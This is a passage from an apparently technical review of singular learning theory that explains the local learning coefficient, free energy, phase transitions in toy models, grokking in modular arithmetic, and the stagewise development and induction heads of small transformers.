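According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), γ has to let the sampler explore the whole minimum without letting it reach neighbouring ones. If the pull is too strong, it overwhelms the gradient, and the samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss. If it is too weak, the sampler may reach a region with a lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative, although the true coefficient cannot be. Steps that are too small tend to give underestimates, because the sampler has not spread out fully, and steps that are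 too large can make it unstable. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the pull gives the same coefficient as a ball with a hard edge.

They checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which have an exact formula for the learning coefficient λ. The estimates closely matched the formula for networks with up to 100 million weights, both at the correct weights and at weights found by SGD. However, they had to choose new settings for each range of sizes, and ordinary networks have no known exact values to compare the estimates with. The formula also shows that the number of weights in a network can be a poor guide to its complexity. Among randomly generated linear networks, λ tended to fall as they added layers, even though the number of weights rose.

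Lau and colleagues had no exact LLC values for ResNet18, a standard image network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with different settings, repeating each experiment five times. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Most of the networks reached a training loss of about zero, so the LLC estimates showed a difference that the training loss could not. Lau and colleagues recommend using the estimates for relative comparisons like this one, in which the networks share a design, a task and sampling settings.

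The local volume measure in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* is closely related to the LLC, but it gives the volume at a chosen tolerance instead of the rate at which volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases. It defines that volume by how much the network's outputs change rather than by the loss, so it also applies far from a minimum. It needs only a few samples, whereas the LLC sampler can take many passes through the data.

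### From volume to phase transitions

In SLT, the LLC and the loss together determine which solution a Bayesian learner gives the highest probability. The learner gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL), where L is that setting's average loss on the n examples. The probability of a region of weights therefore depends on both how low the loss gets there and how large a volume of weights has a loss close to that minimum.

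If the best weights in the region have loss L, they contribute a factor of exp(−nL). The volume law contributes a factor of n^(−λ), because only weights with an excess loss below about 1/n keep most of their probability, and their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. Taking minus the logarithm of the product gives the region's *free energy*,

F ≈ nL + λ·log n,

apart from a constant and some smaller terms. The region with the lower free energy has the higher probability, and a difference of 1 in free energy makes it e (about 2.7) times as likely.

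The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only in proportion to log n, so a good fit matters more as the amount of data grows. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 30. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 569 and 697, so the simpler solution is overwhelmingly more likely. The free energies are equal when 0.01n = 20·log n, at about n = 19,800. Above that, the more accurate solution is more likely.

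The switch is also abrupt. The simpler solution is about 1,100 times as likely as the more complex one at 19,000 examples, but at 21,000 the more complex one is about 57,000 times as likely as the simpler. Neither solution changes gradually into the other, so this is a phase transition in the strict sense, with the number of examples as the control parameter.

The formula is exact only in the limit of large n, but a transition happens at a particular n. We need experiments to check whether the approximation is good enough at that n.

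### Polygons in a toy model

Chen and colleagues tested it on the toy model of superposition, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. In the version with six features, the network receives six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, compresses them into two numbers, and then tries to reconstruct all six.

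The network assigns each feature an arrow in a plane. The features are easiest to tell apart when their arrows point in well-separated directions, and the important solutions are regular polygons with an arrow pointing at each corner. A 5-gon represents five of the six features, while a 6-gon represents all six and has a lower loss (0.04819 compared with 0.06874).

For these two solutions, the LLC is half the number of independent directions in which a small change raises the loss. The network's 18 adjustable numbers are two coordinates for each arrow and one offset (or *bias*) for each output. Rotating a whole polygon doesn't change the loss, so the 6-gon has 17 directions that raise the loss and an LLC of 8.5. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can also vary without effect, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7.

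The two main terms of the free energy alone predict a switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for the prior, which favours small weights and so penalises the 6-gon's longer arrows. This raised the prediction to 601. They then sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution with a general-purpose method, using ten datasets of each size, and sorted the samples by number of corners. The samples switched from 5-gons to 6-gons between 600 and 700 examples.

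This is good evidence that the theory can work at moderate sample sizes. But the constant accounts for about a quarter of the predicted value, and Chen and colleagues write that such constants are not well understood. In a large network, nobody knows the constants, and usually nobody has a list of the competing solutions.

They also trained the same model in the ordinary way, with SGD on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, starting close to a 4-gon. In a minority of the 30 runs, the loss stayed level for a while and then dropped suddenly, in some runs more than once. During each plateau the arrows formed one of the polygons already identified, and the estimated LLC rose whenever the loss dropped. One run went through two kinds of 4-gon before reaching the 5-gon.

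In these runs, unlike in a Bayesian transition, the number of examples stays fixed and the weights have to pass through the values between one polygon and the next. By the free energy formula, the 6-gon is about 1,700 times as likely as the 5-gon at 1,000 examples, but Chen and colleagues never saw a training run move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. They suggest that a barrier may separate the two, or that the move is possible but improbable at each step. So a developer couldn't predict which Bayesian transitions a training run will go through, even from a correct list of them.

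Conversely, they conjecture that every transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition. If the constants are ignored, a Bayesian transition to a solution with lower loss requires a rise in λ. Otherwise the new solution would have the lower free energy at every n, so there would be no transition. All the transitions they saw in training met this condition. When they included the constants, the analysis was inconclusive for two transitions between 4-gons.

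The test is fairly weak. Theories of linear networks had already suggested, under other definitions of complexity, that training moves from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. The loss is also not smooth enough for the standard theory to apply at the 4-gons, where most of the observed transitions begin. At some of these points, the sampler moved to a polygon with a lower loss and the estimates were negative, though still in the right order. Chen and colleagues obtained sensible values by choosing a separate step size for each kind of polygon.

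### Further tests with mixed results

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict when a transition will happen. The idea comes from chemistry, where the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on an energy. If training behaves the same way, the logarithm of the time to a transition should vary linearly with the change in free energy.

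The first test used *grokking*, in which a network suddenly does well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. The fitted line sloped in the expected direction but explained little of the variation. A second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, gave a slope in the opposite direction. The slope changed sign when a cruder method was used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive.

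Neither test directly tests the chemical analogy. The speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the starting materials and the products, not on the difference between them. Lakkapragada measured only the difference, and lists a method for estimating the barriers as future work.

Another experiment estimated the LLC of a linear network that compresses 100 numbers into r numbers and expands them to 100 again. The theoretical value is 100r − 0.5r². The curve that best fit the estimates was about 87r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but is roughly 13% too low. For networks with relu layers that compress and reconstruct their input, the estimates rose almost exactly linearly with the number of dimensions in the data, but there is no theoretical value to compare them with.

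The LLC estimates differed most clearly from theory for polynomials. A polynomial is a regular model, so its LLC should be half the number of its coefficients. The estimates were lower, and they fell further when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Lakkapragada's suggestion that different coefficients can give the same function on a limited interval can't be right, because two different polynomials agree at only finitely many points.

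A likelier explanation is that many coefficients hardly affect the loss. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x¹⁰⁰ is smaller than 10⁻³⁰, so the sampler can change the coefficient of x¹⁰⁰ enormously with no visible effect on the loss. The LLC is defined for infinitely small tolerances, at which even this coefficient counts, but the estimator works at a tolerance set by the amount of data. An estimate may therefore measure reasonably well how many directions matter in practice and still be far from the theoretical LLC.

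### Does the coefficient belong to the function?

Two networks that compute the same function can have different LLCs, even though rescaling a relu network changes neither its function nor its LLC. For example, take a network with two linear layers, f(x) = ABx, where A and B are 2×2 matrices, and suppose the correct output is always zero. The loss is ‖AB‖², the sum of the squares of the four entries of the product. Every pair with AB = 0 is a perfect solution and computes the same function.

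In one solution, A is the identity matrix and B is zero. If we change both matrices slightly, their product is approximately the new B. All four entries of B must therefore stay small to keep the loss low, while A can vary freely. The loss is quadratic in four directions, so λ is 2. The same holds for any invertible A.

In another solution, A keeps the first coordinate and erases the second, while B keeps the second and erases the first. Both matrices have rank one. Call the nudges to their entries a₁₁, a₁₂ and so on for A, and b₁₁, b₁₂ and so on for B. To first order, the product is

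| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | b₁₁ | a₁₂ + b₁₂ |
| Row 2 | 0 | a₂₂ |

The bottom-left entry is a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁, which is tiny whenever b₁₁ and a₂₂ are small. Only three combinations of the weights matter, so λ is 3/2. At a tolerance of one in a million, the difference of ½ in the exponent makes the volume around the rank-one solution about a thousand times larger, ignoring constant factors.

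So the LLC belongs to a set of weights rather than to a function, but SLT also has a quantity that depends less on the choice of weights. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, follows Watanabe in defining *the* learning coefficient as the smallest local value among all the parameters that give the correct predictions. For the pair of matrices, this minimum is 3/2, by the exact formula for linear networks. The minimum is a property of the function if the network design and the distribution of inputs are fixed. It also connects the theory to the counting experiments, because the solutions with the lowest coefficient take up nearly all the volume as the tolerance shrinks.

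The minimum is hard to find, however. Kurumadani's formula gives only an upper bound, which is 2 in the matrix example, and an LLC measured at trained weights is also an upper bound. A low value shows that the network's design allows a simple way to compute the function, but a high value may only mean that training found a needlessly complex one.

The LLC's dependence on the weights can help predict what a network will learn next. With A invertible and B zero, a small change to B can make the product equal to any small matrix. In the rank-one solution, small changes to the weights have no first-order effect on the bottom-left entry of the product. The two networks behave identically but have different LLCs, and further training would change them differently.

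The coefficient also depends on the data. If the inputs to the two-weight relu network are all negative, the output is zero for all weights near (1, 1), so the loss is flat there and λ is zero. Likewise, the LLC of a large model does not reflect behaviour that would appear only on inputs outside the distribution used to measure the loss, unless the same weights also affect the model's behaviour within that distribution.

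Finally, the LLC (λ) depends on the network's design. Lau and colleagues show this with an artificial model that has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is a very simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes f₁, and λ is ½. At w = 0 it computes f₂, and λ is only 1/16, because w⁸ stays close to zero when w moves a little. By this measure, the lookup table is therefore simpler than f₁.

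Lau and colleagues included this example partly in response to the critic Joar Skalse, who had argued that it would be circular to explain the simplicity bias of neural networks by their preference for a low LLC. They agree, because the LLC describes only what is easy for a given design, and a separate argument is needed to show that the functions that are easy for real networks are also the ones with short programs. They suspect there is such an argument, because the weights of a real network act more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions. This is still an intuition, and a side experiment by Lakkapragada gives a reason for caution. On data from a sine curve, a wide relu network that memorised the data had a lower LLC than a small model built from sine waves, which generalised.

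### Bits and programs

The link between the LLC and description length is nevertheless exact in one respect. Lau and colleagues note that if the weights within a tolerance fill a fraction p of the ball, it takes log₂(1/p) bits to single them out. When m is 1, halving an already small tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so singling out the weights takes λ more bits, or 30 more for a solution with an LLC of 30.

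The free energy can then be read as a description length. The principle of *minimum description length* says that the best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the description of the model itself. Suppose a sender wants to transmit n labels to a receiver who already has the inputs and knows the network's design. The sender first transmits the weights and then uses the network's predictions to encode the labels, which takes nL units of information. An error of ε in the average loss adds nε units, so specifying the weights more finely than ε = 1/n gains little. At that precision the weights take about λ·log n units, and the total is nL + λ·log n, the same as the free energy.

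In the earlier example with coefficients of 10 and 30, sending the weights takes about 133 bits for the simpler solution and 399 bits for the complex one when there are 10,000 examples. The complex solution fits better, but this saves only about 144 bits on the labels, so the simpler one gives the shorter message. Past 19,800 examples, the saving on the labels exceeds the extra bits needed for the weights, and the complex solution gives the shorter message.

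The LLC is still not a measure of Kolmogorov complexity, because the receiver in the story already has the network's design, which in the lookup-table model includes the whole table. The design and the weights together form a program that approximately computes the function, so their combined length is an upper bound on the complexity of that approximation. It is not a lower bound, because there may be a much shorter program that the network can't imitate with a short description of its weights. Parity is probably an example for some designs.

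The LLC also measures only how fast the number of bits needed to describe the weights grows with precision. The constant c in the volume law affects the total number of bits too, and when two solutions have similar LLCs, it can change which one has the shorter description at realistic amounts of data. The preference for short descriptions is proved for Bayesian learners. Lau and colleagues suspect that it also holds for SGD, but nobody has proved this, and in the toy model SGD never switched from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which a Bayesian learner would favour.

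## Modular arithmetic and sudden generalisation

Grokking is the best-studied sudden change in neural networks, and one of the few where researchers know in detail what the network computes afterwards. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), after training networks on arithmetic modulo a prime number. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 90 + 10 is 3 modulo 97. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and has to learn how the numbers relate from the equations alone.

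In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a small transformer (the network design behind most language models) on division modulo 97. They trained it on half of the 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy showed little sign of improvement until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to become close to perfect. The test loss rose between about 100 and 100,000 steps, so a developer watching it would have had good reason to stop training early.

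With more training data, however, the training and test curves rose almost together. For x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the equations.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer learns for addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data), each of which was a single training step. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

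The algorithm treats addition as rotation. If a dial has 113 evenly spaced marks, turning it from zero by a marks and then by b marks leaves it at a + b modulo 113, because a full turn brings it back to zero. The network represents each turn by its cosine and sine, using an angle of w = 2πk/113 per unit, where k is a whole number called the frequency.

1. The first layer converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
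2. The middle of the network combines them using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the last layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This takes only multiplication by fixed weights, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on the inputs.
4. The network adds up these values over several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

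Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct answer, but with a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one mark short of a full turn. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores only about 1.4.

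The evidence for this algorithm is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five cut it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the ten directions that the last layer uses (a cosine and a sine for each frequency), the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

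### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They used two *progress measures*, quantities that change fairly smoothly while the network's behaviour seems not to change. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the rotation algorithm improves. The *excluded loss* is the training loss when those frequencies are removed from the output. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies and survive this removal, so the excluded loss rises when the network stops relying on them.

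| Period | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The network therefore builds the rotation algorithm over about 8,000 epochs, while neither the training loss nor the test loss changes. Test performance jumps afterwards, as weight decay removes the remaining memorised answers.

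These measures have a serious limitation as a warning system. Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies from the finished network, and other training runs can settle on different ones. So although the restricted loss shows that the change was gradual, only someone who already knows the final algorithm can compute it. Nanda and colleagues also write that they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

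### Why the general solution replaces the memorised one

The memorising network already gets every training example right, so it isn't obvious why training should replace it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this by weight decay. A *circuit* is a mechanism that turns the network's inputs into output scores. Even when every answer is correct, the loss can still fall if the network becomes more confident, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The circuit that produces higher scores from the same total size of weights (the more *efficient* one) therefore grows at the expense of the other.

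On this account, grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated the two circuits as fixed lookup tables with adjustable strengths, and the simulation showed the usual delay before the test loss fell. The test loss never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and it fell immediately when they made both tables equally quick to learn.

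Efficiency is a kind of simplicity, close to ranking functions by the smallest weights that can compute them. It also depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit must store more for nearly every new training example, while the rotation algorithm handles new examples without changing. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient.

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. To get networks that only memorised, they trained on random labels. To get networks that only generalised, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, but the generalising networks did not.

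The theory also predicted *ungrokking*, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all the pairs until its test accuracy was perfect, then continued training on only some of them. If the remaining set was small enough, the network's accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. This happened without any new material, whereas networks often forget old skills because they train on something new. The fall occurred over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and that range barely changed with the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts both results, because the strength of weight decay does not affect which circuit is more efficient.

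Near the critical size, the two circuits might also coexist and give middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call *semi-grokking*. They found at least six clear cases in 200 runs, including one where test accuracy settled at 83%. These cases are weaker support for the theory, which is compatible with semi-grokking but does not imply it. Varma and colleagues also suspect that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more training.

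The main gap in the theory is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' best-known run. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a weaker bias in the same direction as weight decay, which would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay but still possible. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation (a method that discourages complex solutions). The disagreement may arise because those runs lasted 40,000 steps on the full training set, while Power and colleagues' run lasted a million steps on small random batches.

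### What sets the length of the delay

Networks take much longer to generalise when they have less training data. For a task based on rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network was trained on 25–30% of the data, removing one percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore make training five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. Varma and colleagues list this steep increase as an unsolved puzzle, since their theory predicts which circuit the network should end up using but not how long this takes. The dissertation *On the Emergent Structures of Deep Neural Networks* finds that networks learn modular arithmetic only above minimum values of both data diversity and network size.

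Weight decay shortens the delay and reduces the data required. On the five-object task, training with weight decay needed less than half as many examples as training with most of the other changes Power and colleagues tried.

The initial size of the weights affects how long a network takes to generalise, because weight decay takes time to shrink them. *Omnigrok* (2022) traces grokking to a mismatch between the training loss and the test loss when the weights are large. A network with large weights can fit the training data in many ways, but it needs smaller weights to perform well on the test data. It therefore overfits quickly, then generalises later as its weights slowly shrink. If weight decay multiplies the weights by 0.999 at each step and nothing else affects their size, weights that start eight times too large need about 2,100 steps to shrink to the right size. If the decay is ten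 times weaker, they need about 21,000. The *Omnigrok* experiments also produced grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules by starting with unusually large weights, although the effect was much less dramatic than in arithmetic.

### Does the network become simpler?

If the general solution is simpler, the network's complexity should fall as it groks. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tested this by compressing the weights. A direct attempt fails because most of what a file compressor finds in the weights is random noise left over from initialisation and training. They therefore simplified the weights first, as follows:

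1. Replace each weight matrix with an approximation that uses fewer independent directions, when this saves space.
2. Round the resulting numbers to a coarse grid.
3. Check that the training loss has changed by less than a tolerance ε, and reject the simplification if it has not.
4. Compress the result with an ordinary file compressor and record its size.
5. Search over different degrees of approximation and rounding for the smallest file.

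The file size is an upper bound on the complexity of a network that performs about as well on the training data. On four modular arithmetic tasks, the file size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation never generalised, and their complexity stayed high.

A crude measure of complexity could miss the change entirely. Compressing the raw weights gave an almost flat line. Rounding alone gave bounds about twice as large and did not show the rise and fall in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction.

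Two features of the experiment make the fall less impressive than it looks. In the main results, DeMoss and colleagues trained the networks with an added penalty on the effective number of directions in each weight matrix, which their compression method also exploits. They were therefore partly training for the result they measured. The main tolerance, ε = 1, is also loose. It allows compression to reduce the typical probability a network gives the correct training answers from nearly 100% to 37%. However, the rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances.

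The order of events also bears on whether simplification causes generalisation. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracks the effective rank of a weight matrix, which is roughly the number of independent directions it uses. In 29 transformer runs, every network fitted its training data within 250 steps but did not start to grok until between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank first fell to about 60% of its initial value because weight decay removed the random starting weights. A second, sharp drop came only after grokking had started. In a simpler type of network, the rank fell by about 10.5% in runs that grokked but by only 1.1% in runs that memorised random labels. Compression therefore accompanies generalisation rather than fitting the training data, but this kind of compression comes too late to trigger grokking.

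Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, measured the LLC instead. They trained small networks, with squaring in place of relu, on addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 runs, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy climbed, even though they estimated it from the training data alone. The trace of the Hessian, the older measure of sharpness, at first rose and fell with the LLC. After the network had generalised, the trace started to rise again while the LLC kept falling, so only the LLC indicated that the network was still becoming simpler.

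Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC, but these do not explain the fall, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments. For a network with K hidden units and modulus p, the formula for a memorising solution gives at most pK/2, and the formula for a generic generalising solution gives K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, these are at most 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for generalising, whereas a fall would require the generalising value to be lower. The two numbers are not really comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the second. Cullen and colleagues also note that the true value for the generalising solution may be lower if some hidden units duplicate others.

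Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct ranking of the solutions would not show when the network switches between them. Lakkapragada's attempts to predict the timing from free energy were inconclusive.

de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, argue that the late simplification is a side effect that training does not actively pursue. They trained transformers without weight decay and measured the mutual information between the inputs and the network's internal units, meaning how much the state of a unit reveals about the input. It rose while the network fitted the data, then fell as the network generalised. On modular division, the training error vanished after about 5,000 steps, but generalisation took about 100,000. They propose that the second stage is so long because the training objective does not ask for it, and that an algorithm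 designed to encourage compression could shorten it.

They describe the proposal as speculative, and it fits some cases better than others. With weight decay, the objective does reward the late stage, because it includes a penalty that falls as the network loses its memorised answers. Even without weight decay, this kind of loss never reaches exactly zero, so gradient descent can keep reducing it. The measurement is also questionable. Each input always puts a unit in the same state, so the estimated mutual information only measures how widely the unit's values spread over the bins used to count them, and it depends on the bins' width.

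### Is grokking a phase transition?

Grokking seems to be a slow process with a sudden visible effect. A gradual change in the balance between two circuits can produce a jump in accuracy, because an answer counts as wrong until the correct option scores highest. This cannot be the whole explanation, because test loss also drops suddenly and has no such threshold. Nanda and colleagues attribute that drop to the rapid removal of memorised answers once the general algorithm is complete. The change therefore does speed up late in training, although the general algorithm develops gradually.

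The case for a strict phase transition is stronger if the control parameter is the amount of data. In the ungrokking experiments, Varma and colleagues trained each network until it converged, and found a narrow range of dataset sizes separating two kinds of solution. They had predicted this from a theory of what the two solutions are.

Their simulation shows that such a change could be either smooth or abrupt. Suppose the general circuit contributes g to the required score on the training data and the memorising circuit contributes m. If multiplying all of a circuit's weights by some factor multiplies its output by that factor to the power κ, and if the squared sizes of the two circuits add up, the total cost is

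P_G²·g^(2/κ) + P_M²·m^(2/κ),

where P_G and P_M are the sizes of the weights that each circuit needs for a score of 1. When κ is 1, the cheapest mixture has g/m = P_M²/P_G², so the balance shifts smoothly as memorising becomes more expensive. When κ is 4 and the circuits are equally efficient, an even mixture costs 41% more than using either one alone. The cheapest solution then jumps from one circuit to the other, like the jump in the chain of three weights described earlier. Semi-grokking looks more like the smooth case, although Varma and colleagues suspect that the plateaus come from a series of different generalising circuits, each more efficient than the last.

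To settle the matter, researchers would need to check whether the change becomes sharper in larger systems, and whether a network starting from random weights switches at the same dataset size as one that has already grokked. The second check is hard because grokking takes so long near the critical size.

Theory predicts strict transitions in simpler models. Cullen and colleagues cite work from 2024 by Rubin and colleagues, who describe grokking as a first-order transition in a two-layer network, and by Žunkovič and Ilievski, who built exactly solvable models of grokking. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also derives a sharp transition in a simplified model, but presents the extension to transformers as a hypothesis, not a proof about SGD.

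### Looking for grokking in language models

Modular arithmetic is unusual because it has one inefficient solution that networks learn quickly and one efficient solution that they learn slowly, with nothing in between. Varma and colleagues expect language models to need many circuits that form at different speeds, so there may be no single jump in generalisation. Language models also train on most of their data only about once during pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, which makes it hard to separate memorising from generalising.

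Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they lightly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. Different groups of data reached a low loss at different times, and performance on related test questions improved later, so the whole model did not grok at a single moment. The delay was longer for the groups that the model learned last.

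Li and colleagues call this local grokking, but their design makes sudden improvement hard to avoid. They grouped test questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly, so each group's accuracy was bound to rise around that checkpoint. They then matched these groups to training data with similar content. A delay between learning the training text and answering the matched questions may only mean that answering the questions is harder than predicting the text.

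Their measurements inside the model do not depend on that grouping. OLMoE is a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer sends a piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks. After the loss on a text levelled off, the routes that different texts took became more similar, and each text's route became more consistent from layer to layer. Both measures correlated strongly with test performance, but with only ten checkpoints, almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

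Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, made a comparison closer to the original experiments. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and found the shortest phrase in each pair that contains the contrast and the context it depends on. A pair counted as training data if its phrase had occurred in the pretraining text during the period they studied, and as test data otherwise. Generalisation to the unseen phrases came late for five grammatical phenomena. The training and test pairs test the same rules, so the delay cannot come from comparing different tasks, as it might in the OLMoE study. However, the unseen phrases probably contain rarer words, which could also slow learning.

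## Stages in the training of language models

Language models learn other things besides grammatical rules at different times in training. Early on, transformers become much better at using the beginning of a text to predict the rest, and at about the same time they form a mechanism called an *induction head*. This change stands out because researchers know which parts of the network produce it, and induction heads have become a test case for whether the LLC can mark stages in the training of a language model.

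### Completing a repeated sequence

A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An attention head, one of several units in an attention layer, gives a weight to each earlier position in the text and copies information mostly from the positions with the highest weights. Suppose a story introduces a character with the invented name Vek Tolan, and the token "Vek" appears again a page later. The training data cannot have taught the model what follows "Vek", but two heads in different layers can work it out from the story:

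1. At every position, a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer copies in the token just before it. The position of "Tolan" now carries the information that "Vek" came before.
2. At the second "Vek", the induction head in a later layer gives most of its weight to the earlier position that carries "Vek" as its previous token, which is the position of "Tolan".
3. The induction head copies "Tolan" forward and raises its score as the next token.

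Together the two heads form an *induction circuit*, which works for any repeated sequence. The circuit normally needs two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output.

*In-context learning* is a model's use of earlier text to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. It is often measured as the loss at a late position in the text minus the loss at an early one, so a lower score means the model makes better use of the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that induction heads form within a narrow window early in training, and that in-context learning improves sharply in the same window. The change is visible as a bump in the training loss. Changes to the network's design that shifted when the heads could form also shifted when the improvement occurred. The evidence that the heads produce in-context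 learning was direct and causal in small models made only of attention layers, but mostly correlational in large models.

This is a phase change in the loose sense. If a phase transition underlies it, the free energy formula suggests that the LLC should change too.

### Dividing a training run into stages

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) of two small transformers during training. One was a language model with about three million weights in two attention layers, the design Olsson and colleagues had used to study induction heads. It learned to predict the next token in varied text.

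The other model had about 50,000 weights and solved regression problems. Each problem has a hidden list of numbers t. The model receives a series of inputs x, each with an answer y equal to t·x plus noise, and has to predict the answer for the next input. Because t is different in every problem, the model can do well only by inferring it from the earlier pairs, which is a simple form of in-context learning.

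Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the resulting curve and computed its slope against the logarithm of training time. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the slope was close to zero, so a stage ends when the LLC stops rising or falling, even briefly. They expected the LLC to stay level while the network stayed near one kind of solution and to change while it moved to another, a pattern Chen and colleagues had seen in the toy model of superposition. After fixing the boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in the networks' behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

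| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the network learns or forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| Language 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases of three or four tokens; use of position |
| Language 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| Language 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads; in-context learning |
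| Language 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |
| Regression 1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best guess that ignores the earlier pairs |
| Regression 2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| Regression 3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse predictions on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same, as more weights shrink to zero |
| Regression 5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

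By the end of the first stage, the language model's predictions were close to how often one token follows another in the data. In the second stage, the model began to depend on the positions of tokens. Hoogland and colleagues tested this by setting the model's positional information to zero. This had little effect on the loss before the second stage and a growing effect during it.

The heads that would later form the induction circuit also began to connect during the second stage, meaning that the second-layer heads started to read from the same internal directions that the first-layer heads wrote to. The circuit was not yet visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Two first-layer heads then became previous-token heads over the third and fourth stages, and two second-layer heads became induction heads in the fourth.

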